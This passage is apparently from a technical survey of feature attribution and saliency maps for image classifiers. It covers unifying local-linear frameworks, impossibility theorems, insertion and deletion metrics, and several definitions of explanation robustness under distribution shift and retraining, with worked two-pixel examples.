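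They argue that most attribution methods fail the test. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several definitions of "computable" that turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that they had captured the idea. Attribution methods also offer several definitions of "important to the prediction", but they give very different scores, so they cannot all formalise the same idea. One possible reply is that each method formalises a different idea. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes roughly this view. It argues that scores are meaningful only relative to assumptions such as the reference input and the kind of perturbation, and it proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

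The question itself can also be ambiguous, whatever method is used to answer it. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from "Why dog?" A wet nose might matter a great deal in explaining why the image shows a dog, but hardly at all in explaining why it shows a husky and not a shih-tzu.

Some explanations come with a definite condition for being true. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the network to give the same class when all other pixels are masked. A researcher can check one by masking the other pixels, running the network to see whether the class stays the same, and confirming that no smaller subset of the explanation is enough.

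But an image can have several such sets. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided 5,000 photographs into 7-by-7 grids and searched for small regions that preserved at least 90% of a convolutional network's confidence. For about 80% of the photographs, a region with at most a fifth of the pixels was enough. About 30% had more than one such region, even when two regions could share at most one of the 49 cells. A heat map can colour both regions but cannot show that either alone would be enough.

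### Why one linear model over all pixels means little

An analyst could test the predictions of a single linear surrogate for all images, but its weights would belong to pixel positions, which have no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, argue that pixel scores make sense only if the patterns they pick out match concepts people recognise, such as a zebra crossing. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) goes further, arguing that single pixels are never influential by themselves, because the information is almost always in edges, textures and other patterns.

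Suppose a network's output doesn't depend on where a dog stands in the frame, and every photograph is equally likely to appear shifted by any amount, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite one. Then no linear surrogate can have a lower average squared error than the best one that uses only the picture's average colour. Shifting all of a surrogate's weights leaves this error unchanged, and because squared error is convex, averaging the shifted versions cannot increase it. The averaged surrogate has the same weight at every position, so it uses only the average colour.

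Medical images are sometimes an exception. Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, call images aligned if each pixel position shows the same part of the object in every image. Photographs of the retina are aligned once the right eyes are flipped, and the landmarks are still visible in an average of 1,714 of them. Brain scans are aligned after registration, and chest X-rays tend to be aligned naturally. For each of three eye diseases, they averaged the Grad-CAM maps of correctly diagnosed images, weighted by the network's confidence, to get one map per disease. They report that these maps agree with what doctors know about where the diseases appear. The maps depend on how the images are framed, though, so another hospital that positions its patients differently could break the alignment.

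For ordinary photographs, a global explanation needs units that keep their meaning from one image to the next, as columns do from row to row in a table. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses object parts as these units. It matches the parts of each object to labelled parts in similar photographs, and searches for a short list of part-based explanations that covers the network's predictions on the whole dataset. The analyst has to trust the matching as well as the explanation.

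### Eight methods as local linear fits

Within one photograph and slightly altered copies of it, each pixel does keep its meaning. Han and colleagues use this to give saliency maps a common definition. Let $f$ be the network's score for one class, $x_0$ the image, $\xi$ a random perturbation from a neighbourhood $\mathcal Z$, and $\mathcal G$ the set of linear functions. The explanation is

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi),$$

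and the map consists of the weights of $g^*$. The formula has the same form as the one for an ordinary surrogate, with altered copies of one image in place of a population. Eight methods fit it, and they differ only in how they alter the image and in what the linear function has to match:

| Method | Altered copies of the image | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random noise added | The network's slopes |
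| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | The network's slopes |
| C-LIME | Random noise added | The network's outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole image dimmed by a random factor between 0 and 1 | The network's slopes |
| Gradient × Input | Whole image dimmed very slightly | The network's slopes |
| LIME | Random parts blanked out, with copies close to the original counting most | The network's outputs |
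| Kernel SHAP | Random parts blanked out, with Shapley weights | The network's outputs |
| Occlusion | One part blanked out at a time | The drop in the network's output |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to the input, and Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. For the methods that match slopes, Han and colleagues use what they call the gradient-matching loss:

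$$\ell_{gm}=\bigl\|\nabla_\xi f(x_0\oplus\xi)-\nabla_\xi g(x_0\oplus\xi)\bigr\|^2,$$

where $\oplus$ stands for adding or multiplying. If the noise is added and $g$ has weights $w$, the average loss is $\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x_0+\xi)-w\|^2$. The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so

$$w=\mathbb E_\xi\,\nabla f(x_0+\xi).$$

This is SmoothGrad, which becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. If $\xi$ instead multiplies the whole image by a number between 0 and 1, the chain rule introduces a factor of $x_0$, and the same step gives Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Matching slopes doesn't determine the constant in $g$, so the analyst has to set it separately.

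The framework supplies the definition of error that ROPE's worst-case fit lacked. A map is wrong to the extent that its linear function differs from the network's output on copies of the input altered in a specified way.

Han and colleagues also propose a test for choosing among the methods. If the network is linear, with weights $w$, a good method should return $w$. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do, while the other five return each weight multiplied by the pixel's value, so the researchers recommend the first three for continuous inputs. The difference matters when carrying a map over to new data, because for a linear network $w$ is correct for every image, while the multiplied version changes from one image to the next even though the network works the same way on both.

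Several well-known methods fall outside the framework. Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation change the rules for passing derivatives back through the network, so two networks that compute the same function can get different maps. Maps that show only the size of the gradient, as Simonyan and colleagues' did, don't show whether a weight is negative.

Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM because they class it among methods whose maps do not depend on the model, whereas Engelmann and colleagues chose it because they judged it generally faithful. A weaker objection is enough to exclude it, which is that its map cannot be an approximation of the network's function alone. If a network shuffled the cells of the layer that Grad-CAM uses and unshuffled them in the next, its outputs would stay the same but its Grad-CAM map would be scrambled.

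### One function, several maps

The differences are easy to see with two pixels. Let the network's output be the brighter of them,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2),$$

and take the image $(1,\,0.9)$ with a black baseline of $(0,0)$. A real network might behave like this if either of a dog's ears were enough for it to recognise the dog.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
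| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Near this image the output equals $x_1$, so the gradient is $(1,0)$. With SmoothGrad's noise, $x_2$ is the brighter pixel in 24% of the copies. Blanking $x_1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0.9, and blanking $x_2$ leaves it at 1, which gives the occlusion scores. For the Shapley value of $x_1$, there are two orders to average over. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and if it comes after $x_2$, it raises the output from 0.9 to 1:

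$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1+0.1)=0.55,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9+0)=0.45.$$

All of these are calculated correctly, but each is wrong outside its own neighbourhood. The gradient's linear function, $g(x)=x_1$, is exact as long as $x_1$ stays above 0.9. If $x_1$ falls to 0.7, the function gives 0.7, but the true output is 0.9. The occlusion scores are correct for removing either pixel alone, but together they suggest that removing both would lower the output by 0.1, when it would fall by 1.

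The Shapley values don't fit even their own neighbourhood well. The weights that Lundberg and Lee derived force the linear function to be exact when both pixels are visible and when neither is, so it gives 0.55 when only $x_1$ is visible and 0.45 when only $x_2$ is, while the network gives 1 and 0.9. No better fit is possible under those constraints, because a sum of separate contributions can't represent a function for which either pixel is enough.

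### No free lunch

Han and colleagues prove that the trouble is general. Define the distance between the network and the linear functions as the worst error of the best linear function over the whole input space $\mathcal X$:

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \ell(f,g,0,x).$$

By their "no free lunch" theorem, however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

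To prove this, let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the input where the explanation $g^*$ differs most from the network, and let the second neighbourhood be the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$. The largest error of $g^*$ on this line is its largest error anywhere, which is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$, the largest error of the best linear function.

For the two-pixel network with pixel values between 0 and 1, the best linear function is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac14$. Its error is 0.25 at each corner of the square, so $d=0.25$ when the error is the absolute difference. The gradient's function, $x_1$, has no error near the image but an error of 1 at $(0,1)$.

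The theorem puts no limit on where $x_{\text{adv}}$ lies. In pixel space it could well be a pattern of static that no camera would record, in which case the failure would be harmless. If the network is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem is vacuous. For distribution shift, the useful version of $d$ would count only images the network might actually receive, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it.

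Han and colleagues trained a small network to predict countries' life expectancy, then changed the features that each method ranked as least important. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when these features were set to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. Each method did best on perturbations like those in its own definition, so a benchmark's choice of perturbation can determine which method ranks highest.

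### Attributions no better than guessing

A no-free-lunch failure may be far from the image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can fail right next to it. They consider someone who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes slightly. For instance, does the score rise or fall as a pixel gets brighter? The proof has four premises:

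- The method is complete: the attributions sum to the output at $x$ minus the average output on the baseline.
- The method is linear: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get by itself.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question. A black baseline does this for any pixel that isn't nearly black.
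- The class of possible models is rich: whatever a model does within that range, the class contains models that do the same there and follow other, piecewise linear courses outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Two networks that each depend on a single pixel show how the premises combine. Let the pixel's brightness be 0.5, the baseline 0, and the range in question 0.4 to 0.6. Network A outputs the brightness itself. Network B's output rises from 0 to 0.6 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then falls to 0.4 at a brightness of 0.6. Both networks output 0.5 at the image and 0 at the baseline, so by completeness the pixel's attribution must be $0.5-0=0.5$ for both. Yet brightening the pixel raises A's output and lowers B's. Linearity extends this to images with many pixels, because if only one pixel affects the output, it must get the same attribution as it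 would in a one-pixel image.

Nobody who sees only the 0.5 can tell the networks apart. Suppose the person guesses "rises" or "falls" by any rule at all, random ones included. Let $a$ be the lowest probability of a correct guess among the networks whose output rises, and $b$ the lowest among those whose output falls. The theorem is that

$$a+b\le 1,$$

and a coin toss achieves $a=b=\tfrac12$ without any attributions. The same bound applies to telling any two kinds of behaviour apart, including whether the network responds to a pixel at all.

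The plain gradient is not complete, and it distinguishes the two networks. It is $+1$ for network A and $-1$ for network B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity to small enough changes.

Both $a$ and $b$ are worst cases over every network in the class, and training might never produce a network like B. To address this, the researchers first show that, for a very simple family of one-variable functions with a random coefficient, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten convolutional networks on each of three standard image datasets. For ten pixels in each of 20 test images, they tested whether attribution methods could tell if brightening the pixel raised the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Gradients,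 SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data.

The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it appears, because the experiment tests only single pixels. Hardly anyone uses a saliency map to predict the effect of changing one pixel, and such a change barely affects most networks. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, but the experiment doesn't show how well the maps would predict the effect of changing a whole ear or a patch of snow.

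### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask for less. Their analysis, first published in 2025 and revised in November 2026, doesn't require an explanation to answer any particular question, only to rule something out. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models that the reader considers possible. After seeing the prediction at $x_0$, the reader can discard every model that gives a different one. After seeing the explanation, the reader can also discard every model with a different explanation:

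$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},$$
$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

An explanation is informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of inputs, the models in $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ cannot produce every set of outputs that the models in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ can. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because one can bend any such function in a tiny region around $x_0$ to give it the required gradient there without changing its outputs on a finite sample. Limiting how steep the functions can be doesn't help, because the bend can be shallow as well as small. Shapley values are similarly uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

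The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so a thousand maps are no more informative than one. This standard, however, lets readers rule out a model only when they are certain. People who look through a thousand maps usually judge what is likely, and Günther and colleagues leave that case to future research.

In one of their examples, there are two features and all the data lie on the diagonal, where the features are equal. Shapley values also depend on the model's outputs off the diagonal, where there are no data. Two models can therefore have different Shapley values even if their outputs match on every real input. They can also have the same Shapley values when their outputs on real inputs differ. Natural images likewise occupy only a small region of pixel space, called the data manifold, and blanking out superpixels usually produces an image outside it. But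 the proofs are for tabular data, and their consequences for image classifiers have yet to be worked out.

### Assumptions and stated tasks

These theorems rest on not knowing much about the model, and an assumption about it can change the result. Shapley values become informative for decision trees of limited depth, and gradients become informative once there is a limit on how fast they can change. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

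$$\bigl|f(x)-f(x_0)-\nabla f(x_0)^\top(x-x_0)\bigr|\le\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|x-x_0\|^2.$$

With $\beta=2$, the gradient's prediction can be off by at most 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, and by at most 1 at a distance of 1. The two-pixel network has no such $\beta$, because its gradient jumps where the pixels are equal. Readers need the limit along with the map. Being informative is still a weak requirement, because an explanation meets it even if it restricts the model only very close to $x_0$.

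The alternative is to state the task and test it directly. Suppose the question is whether a network's output changes by 1 percentage point or more when one pixel's value changes by up to 5% of its range, and the output is known to change no faster than the pixel does. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a formula showing that five runs of the network at random values of the pixel detect such a change with a probability of at least 92%, and never produce a false positive. For a watermark of ten pixels that can vary independently, they calculate that a 90% chance of detection takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A narrower question, whether painting over the watermark changes this prediction, takes only one extra run. The map is then needed only for choosing which regions to test.

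*AnswerMap* (2026) applies a test of this kind to models that answer questions about pictures. It interprets its map as marking the region that the answer depended on. To test this, it deletes that region, asks the question again, and measures how often correct answers change. It compares this rate with the rate after deleting a random region of equal size, because deleting any part of a picture may change a model's answer.

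Cinà and colleagues do something similar for claims about many images. Each claim has a condition and an expectation, such as "if there is a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80% of the attribution falls on the crossing". Anyone with labelled boxes around the objects can count how often the claim holds. This guards against seeing what one expects in a few chosen maps. However, the count is taken from the maps, so it describes the network only if the maps are right.

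### Insertion and deletion scores

Most research on saliency maps uses a more general test instead of fidelity. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two scores that don't require people to judge which parts of an image should matter. The paper argues that a network may recognise a car by the road beneath it, so a test that rewards maps for marking only the car would penalise the correct explanation.

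Both scores start by ranking the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels in that order and records the probability that the network gives to the original class. For the insertion score, it starts from an empty canvas and restores pixels in the same order. With $d$ pixels,

$$\text{deletion}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}f_c(x_{-k}),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}f_c(x_{+k}),$$

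where $x_{-k}$ is the image without its top $k$ pixels and $x_{+k}$ is the canvas with only those pixels restored. Each score is the area under a curve and lies between 0 and 1. A good map has a low deletion score, because the probability collapses early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early.

Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant colour but inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the image, because masking can introduce false evidence. If both procedures use the same baseline image, restoring the top $k$ pixels is the same as removing the other $d-k$. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that insertion is then deletion with the order reversed. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels,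 which makes their scores hard to compare with those of studies that use all of them.

The two scores can rank maps differently. Deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it in the early steps, while insertion starts far from it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. It prefers deletion because the tested images stay closer to the original.

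Neither score can directly replace fidelity, because insertion and deletion use only the ranking of the pixels, while fidelity compares the surrogate's output with the black box's. In the two-pixel example, the gradient, occlusion and Shapley values all rank $x_1$ above $x_2$. With a black canvas, all three get a deletion score of $(0.9+0)/2=0.45$ and an insertion score of $(1+1)/2=1$, although they differ on whether $x_2$ matters at all. The reverse ranking scores only slightly worse, with 0.5 for deletion and 0.95 for insertion.

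A fidelity of 1 also means perfect agreement for every black box, but the best possible deletion score depends on the network and the image. If a network loses confidence as soon as any few pixels are removed, good and bad maps alike will get low deletion scores. A change in the average score between two hospitals may therefore reflect the network's confidence more than the quality of the maps.

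## What it means for a saliency map to be robust

Before testing whether saliency maps remain robust when moved to a second hospital, one has to decide what should stay the same. Researchers use "robust" for at least four properties. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) cites the ROPE paper for the word's use in connection with distribution shift, but uses it to describe explanations that barely change between similar inputs.

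Let $m_f(x)$ be the map that a method gives for network $f$ and image $x$. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the images at two hospitals, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be a network before and after retraining. Each property requires a different quantity to be small:

| Property | Quantity that should be small |
|---|---|
| Local stability | $\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \lVert m_f(x')-m_f(x)\rVert\,/\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$ |
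| Fidelity under shift | $\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\,[\text{error of } m_f(x) \text{ as a description of } f]$ |
| Stability under retraining | $\mathbb E_{x}\,\lVert m_{f_2}(x)-m_{f_1}(x)\rVert$ |
| Stability of the average map | $\lVert\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,m_f(x)-\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\,m_f(x)\,\rVert$ |

Only fidelity under shift compares the map with what the network does. The other three quantities compare maps with each other, so a method that returned the same map for every image and network would score perfectly on all three.

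### Small changes to the image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced the formula for local stability in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They search the neighbourhood of an image for the altered copy whose map changes most relative to the size of the alteration. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found a copy that people can hardly tell from the original. The network's confidence fell only from 73.08% to 73.07%, but the gradient map looked very different. The search is so slow for images of this size that they ran it on only a few.

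In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) use a similar measure, but they leave out the division and take the largest change over random samples of nearby images. They point out that a constant explanation gets the best possible score on this measure, even though it is useless.

An unstable map can also be correct. The earlier network that outputs the brighter of two pixels, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, has gradient $(1,0)$ at the image $(1,\,0.99)$ and $(0,1)$ at the image $(0.99,\,1)$. Both gradients are exactly right for small enough changes, but the images are only 0.014 apart while the maps are 1.41 apart, a ratio of 100. A method that returned $(0.5,\,0.5)$ for both images would have a ratio of zero but would be wrong about the slopes at both.

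A network might likewise recognise a wolf by the animal in one photograph and by the snow in another, so correct maps of the two would differ. If the network switches abruptly from the animal to the snow as the snow gets deeper, a correct map has to change abruptly too.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a network may want to see everything that affected the output, including background noise, while a person using the network to learn about the subject of the photographs should see only the features it uses consistently. A hospital deciding whether to trust a network with a new scanner is closer to the first case, because a map that leaves out unstable influences could hide the reason the network will fail.

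Khan and colleagues replace the worst case with a probability, which they call astuteness. It is the chance that two inputs from the population have similar maps, given that they are no more than $r$ apart:

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\Pr\nolimits_{x,x'\sim P}\bigl(\lVert m_f(x)-m_f(x')\rVert\le\lambda\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \text{ given }\ \lVert x-x'\rVert\le r\bigr).$$

They prove that smooth networks have astute explanations. Suppose the network's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance for almost all such pairs. Shapley values for $d$ features then meet the condition with $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$ for almost all pairs, provided the network is about as smooth on inputs with hidden features as on real ones. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 image is a feature, $\lambda$ is $448L$, so the guarantee allows large changes in the map. The condition is also hard to check on a sample of real photographs,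 which would contain few pairs to check because two unrelated photographs are almost never close together in pixel space.

### Claims that stay true on shifted images

Fidelity under shift needs a definition of error, and Yeh and colleagues supply one that works for any saliency map. They subtract a random perturbation $I$ from the image and compare the fall in the output that the map predicts with the actual fall:

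$$\text{infidelity}(x)=\mathbb E_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top m_f(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The perturbation might blank out a random square of the image, for example. There are two ways to bring distribution shift into this formula:

- Make a new map for each image at the second hospital and average the infidelity over those images. This tests whether the method describes the network as well there as at the first hospital.
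- Keep the map of the original image and choose $I$ so that $x-I$ is a shifted version of it, such as the same scan with higher contrast. The largest error over a shift set then shows how badly the old map can fail on the new versions.

ROPE optimises fidelity under shift, which means keeping one explanation and testing it on shifted inputs. Most research on saliency maps measures local stability instead. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes existing methods as counting an attribution as robust if it changes little when the input is slightly perturbed. A paper that reports more robust saliency maps may therefore contain no evidence about their fidelity under shift.

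The two properties can even pull in opposite directions, depending on the size of the perturbations. For the brighter-pixel network at $(1,\,0.99)$, the gradient map $(1,0)$ has no error for very small perturbations, whereas the perfectly stable map $(0.5,\,0.5)$ does. Now blank out pixel 1, pixel 2, or both, with equal probability:

| Pixels blanked | Actual fall | Fall predicted by $(1,0)$ | Fall predicted by $(0.5,0.5)$ |
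|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pixel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.995 |

The infidelity is 0.33 for the gradient and 0.16 for the stable map, so the stable map is more faithful here. This fits what Yeh and colleagues found when they averaged explanations over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does. Moderate averaging improved both stability and infidelity in most cases. Too much averaging leads back to the constant map.

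Infidelity depends on the scale of the outputs, which is a drawback when comparing populations. If the network's scores and the maps are both twice as large at the second hospital, the infidelity is four times as high, even though the maps are just as good in relative terms. Dividing the infidelity by the average squared fall in the output would correct for this.

### Maps that should move

If a dog moves from the left of the frame to the right and the network still recognises it by its ears, the bright part of the map should move with the ears. A test that compares the two maps pixel by pixel would count this as a large change. The right requirement is equivariance, which means that moving the image moves the map in the same way. With $T$ for the movement,

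$$m_f(Tx)=T\,m_f(x),$$

whereas invariance would require $m_f(Tx)=m_f(x)$.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn both requirements into scores. They consider networks whose output stays exactly the same under a group $\mathcal G$ of transformations, and average the cosine similarity $s$ between the map they get and the map they should get:

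$$\text{Equiv}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal G}s\bigl(m_f(Tx),\,T\,m_f(x)\bigr).$$

Suppose the saliency map for a strip of four pixels is $(1,0,0,0)$ and becomes $(0,1,0,0)$ when the object moves one pixel to the right. The cosine similarity of the two maps is 0, so the method would fail a test of invariance. If we first apply $T$ to the original map, shifting it one pixel to the right as well, the similarity is 1.

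Some methods explain a prediction by listing the training examples that most influenced it. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue that this list, unlike a saliency map, should stay the same when the object in the image moves, because the network treats the original and shifted images alike.

The equivariance score is useful because it can show that a map is wrong even when no one knows the right one. In one example, transforming a picture of a T-shirt left the network's probability unchanged, but the map from Gradient SHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, did not follow the transformation. Some methods are guaranteed to be equivariant under certain conditions on the baseline. Integrated Gradients, for instance, is equivariant if the baseline looks the same after the transformation, as a black image does. A blurred copy of the original photograph does not meet this condition if it stays in place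 while the object moves.

However, a uniformly grey map also passes the test, because shifting it doesn't change how it looks. The test also assumes that the network's output stays exactly the same when the dog moves, which is only approximately true of ordinary image classifiers. If the move puts the dog in front of a different background and the network uses the background, a correct map may change in ways other than moving with the dog.

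### Similar pixels and similar outputs

Tests of local stability usually treat two images as similar if their pixels are close. Kiourti and colleagues argued in December 2025 that this confuses instability in the explanation method with instability in the network. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of a small photograph of an aeroplane, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and with noise of up to 0.06 it misclassified 85%. A change in the saliency map is weak evidence that the saliency method is unstable if the network's prediction has changed too.

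They therefore propose that similar images must also have similar scores for the predicted class. With $F_y$ for that score before the network converts it to a probability, the set of images similar to $x$ is

$$S(x)=\{\tilde x:\ |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\ \lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2\le\rho\},$$

and their robustness measure is the average distance between $m_f(x)$ and the maps of images in this set. To generate such images they train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The "real" images here are about 1,500 copies of $x$. A new generator is necessary for every image, which takes about 46 seconds for a 32 by 32 photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels.

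They tested the measure on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, using one accurate and one deliberately undertrained network for each. The X-ray networks were 94.5% and 76.5% accurate. The new measure ranked the saliency methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset. On the photographs, however, an older measure of sensitivity ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate network but fourth for the undertrained one.

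A measure of the method alone should rank methods consistently across networks, but a consistent ranking doesn't show that the top-ranked maps are right. A method that always returned the same map would rank first for every network. SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but had the lowest fidelity, measured as the correlation between the attributions of groups of pixels and the effect of removing those pixels.

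The definition of similarity also allows a substantial drop in the network's confidence. In the examples shown, $\delta$ is 5. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's score divides its odds by 148, which can lower the network's confidence from 99.9% to 87%. As printed, the penalty for the generator pushes the score down until it has fallen by at least $\delta$, although the definition allows a fall of at most $\delta$.

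A smaller $\delta$ would not solve the main problem, which is that a network can reach the same score for different reasons. The score alone does not show whether the network used the wolf or the snow. The images $(1,\,0.99)$ and $(0.99,\,1)$ have nearly the same pixels and exactly the same output under the brighter-pixel network, so they count as similar for any $\delta$, but their correct gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

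### Retraining on shifted data

So far the network has stayed the same, but many organisations retrain their models as new data come in. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that the main reason was a low salary, then after the next update give the applicant's credit score as the main reason. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied how much explanations change after such updates. They call an explanation stable if it changes little, and keep "robustness" for cases where the model is fixed, though they note that the literature uses these terms inconsistently.

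They first derive a bound on how far the network's weights $\theta$ move when the training data change from $D_1$ to $D_2$:

$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}+C.$$

Here $L$ is the most that the original network's output changes per unit of distance. Meyer and colleagues compute $d(D_1,D_2)$ by pairing the rows of the two datasets to minimize the total distance between partners. The strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, is $\gamma$, and $C$ is a small constant that depends on the problem. Quadrupling $\gamma$ halves the first term. They then show that the average change in the gradient is at most the change in the weights times a factor. For a network with one hidden layer, this factor is smaller if the weights are small and the activation function has low curvature.

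The derivation assumes that training always finds a unique minimum, which is unrealistic for neural networks, and the researchers use the bounds only to predict which choices should help. To test the predictions, they trained networks with five layers of 50 units on three tabular datasets:

- health and economic data on countries, with life expectancy above or below the median as the label
- loan applications
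- census records of people's incomes

For the loan and income data, they simulated a shift by adding random noise to the training rows. For life expectancy, they used a real one, training first on the data from before 2012 and then on the full dataset. They repeated each experiment ten times. When they retrained from scratch on the life expectancy data, the gradients changed by these average amounts:

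| Network | Average change in the gradient |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.295 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.150 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 0.102 |
| Softplus, $\beta=5$ | 0.076 |

ReLU, a common activation function, has a sharp corner at zero, which softplus rounds off, more so for smaller $\beta$. The baseline for the softplus rows is the ReLU network whose gradient changed by 0.150, so $\beta=5$ roughly halved the change. Continuing to train the old network on the new data changed the gradient slightly less than training from scratch, by 0.122 for ReLU and 0.070 for softplus with $\beta=5$.

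The hundredfold reduction may overstate the benefit of weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the weights and usually the gradients with them, and small gradients cannot differ by much. But Meyer and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't depend on scale, the share of the five most important features that appear in both lists with the same sign. On the loan data, this share also rose with more weight decay and lower curvature, so the benefit is real.

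The choice of explanation method made a large difference too. In a stricter test, the five most important features had to be the same before and after retraining, with the same signs but in any order. On the life expectancy data, 3% of test cases passed with gradients, 6% with LIME, 5% with Kernel SHAP and 90% with SmoothGrad. A method that always listed the same five features with the same signs would score 100%, so these figures alone don't show that SmoothGrad describes either network well.

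Meyer and colleagues did not test images, and the shift in the life expectancy data was mild because the new dataset contained all of the old one. Stability under retraining can also be a failure. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from the marker in the corner of an X-ray, and the hospital retrains it on scans without markers. If the new network uses the lungs, its maps should change. Lower curvature and more weight decay avoid some of this conflict because they make the network itself change less, without altering the explanation method. But a bank or hospital that uses them to get stable explanations may also find that retraining corrects the model's mistakes more slowly.

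### The Explanation Reliability Index

In February 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combined several kinds of stability in one Explanation Reliability Index, or ERI. They start from four axioms:

- A small change to the input changes the explanation by at most a proportional amount.
- If two features carry the same information, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, merging them before or after computing the explanation gives the same result.
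- As a change to the input, the model or the data shrinks to nothing, the reliability score approaches its maximum.
- A small shift in the population changes the average explanation by at most a proportional amount.

Each component of the index converts an amount of change, $\Delta$, into a score of $1/(1+\Delta)$, so that 1 means no change at all. There are scores for noise (ERI-S), redundant features (ERI-R), changes in the model (ERI-M), changes over time (ERI-T) and shifts in the population (ERI-D). The last is

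$$\text{ERI-D}=\frac{1}{1+d\bigl(\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[m_f(x)],\ \mathbb E_{x\sim Q}[m_f(x)]\bigr)},$$

where $d$ is a distance between maps. Sengupta and colleagues prove that local stability limits the change in the average. If no map changes by more than $L$ per unit of change in the image, the distance in the formula is at most $L$ times the average distance one would have to move the images in $P$ to turn them into $Q$. For two collections of photographs that distance is likely to be large, and the limit correspondingly weak.

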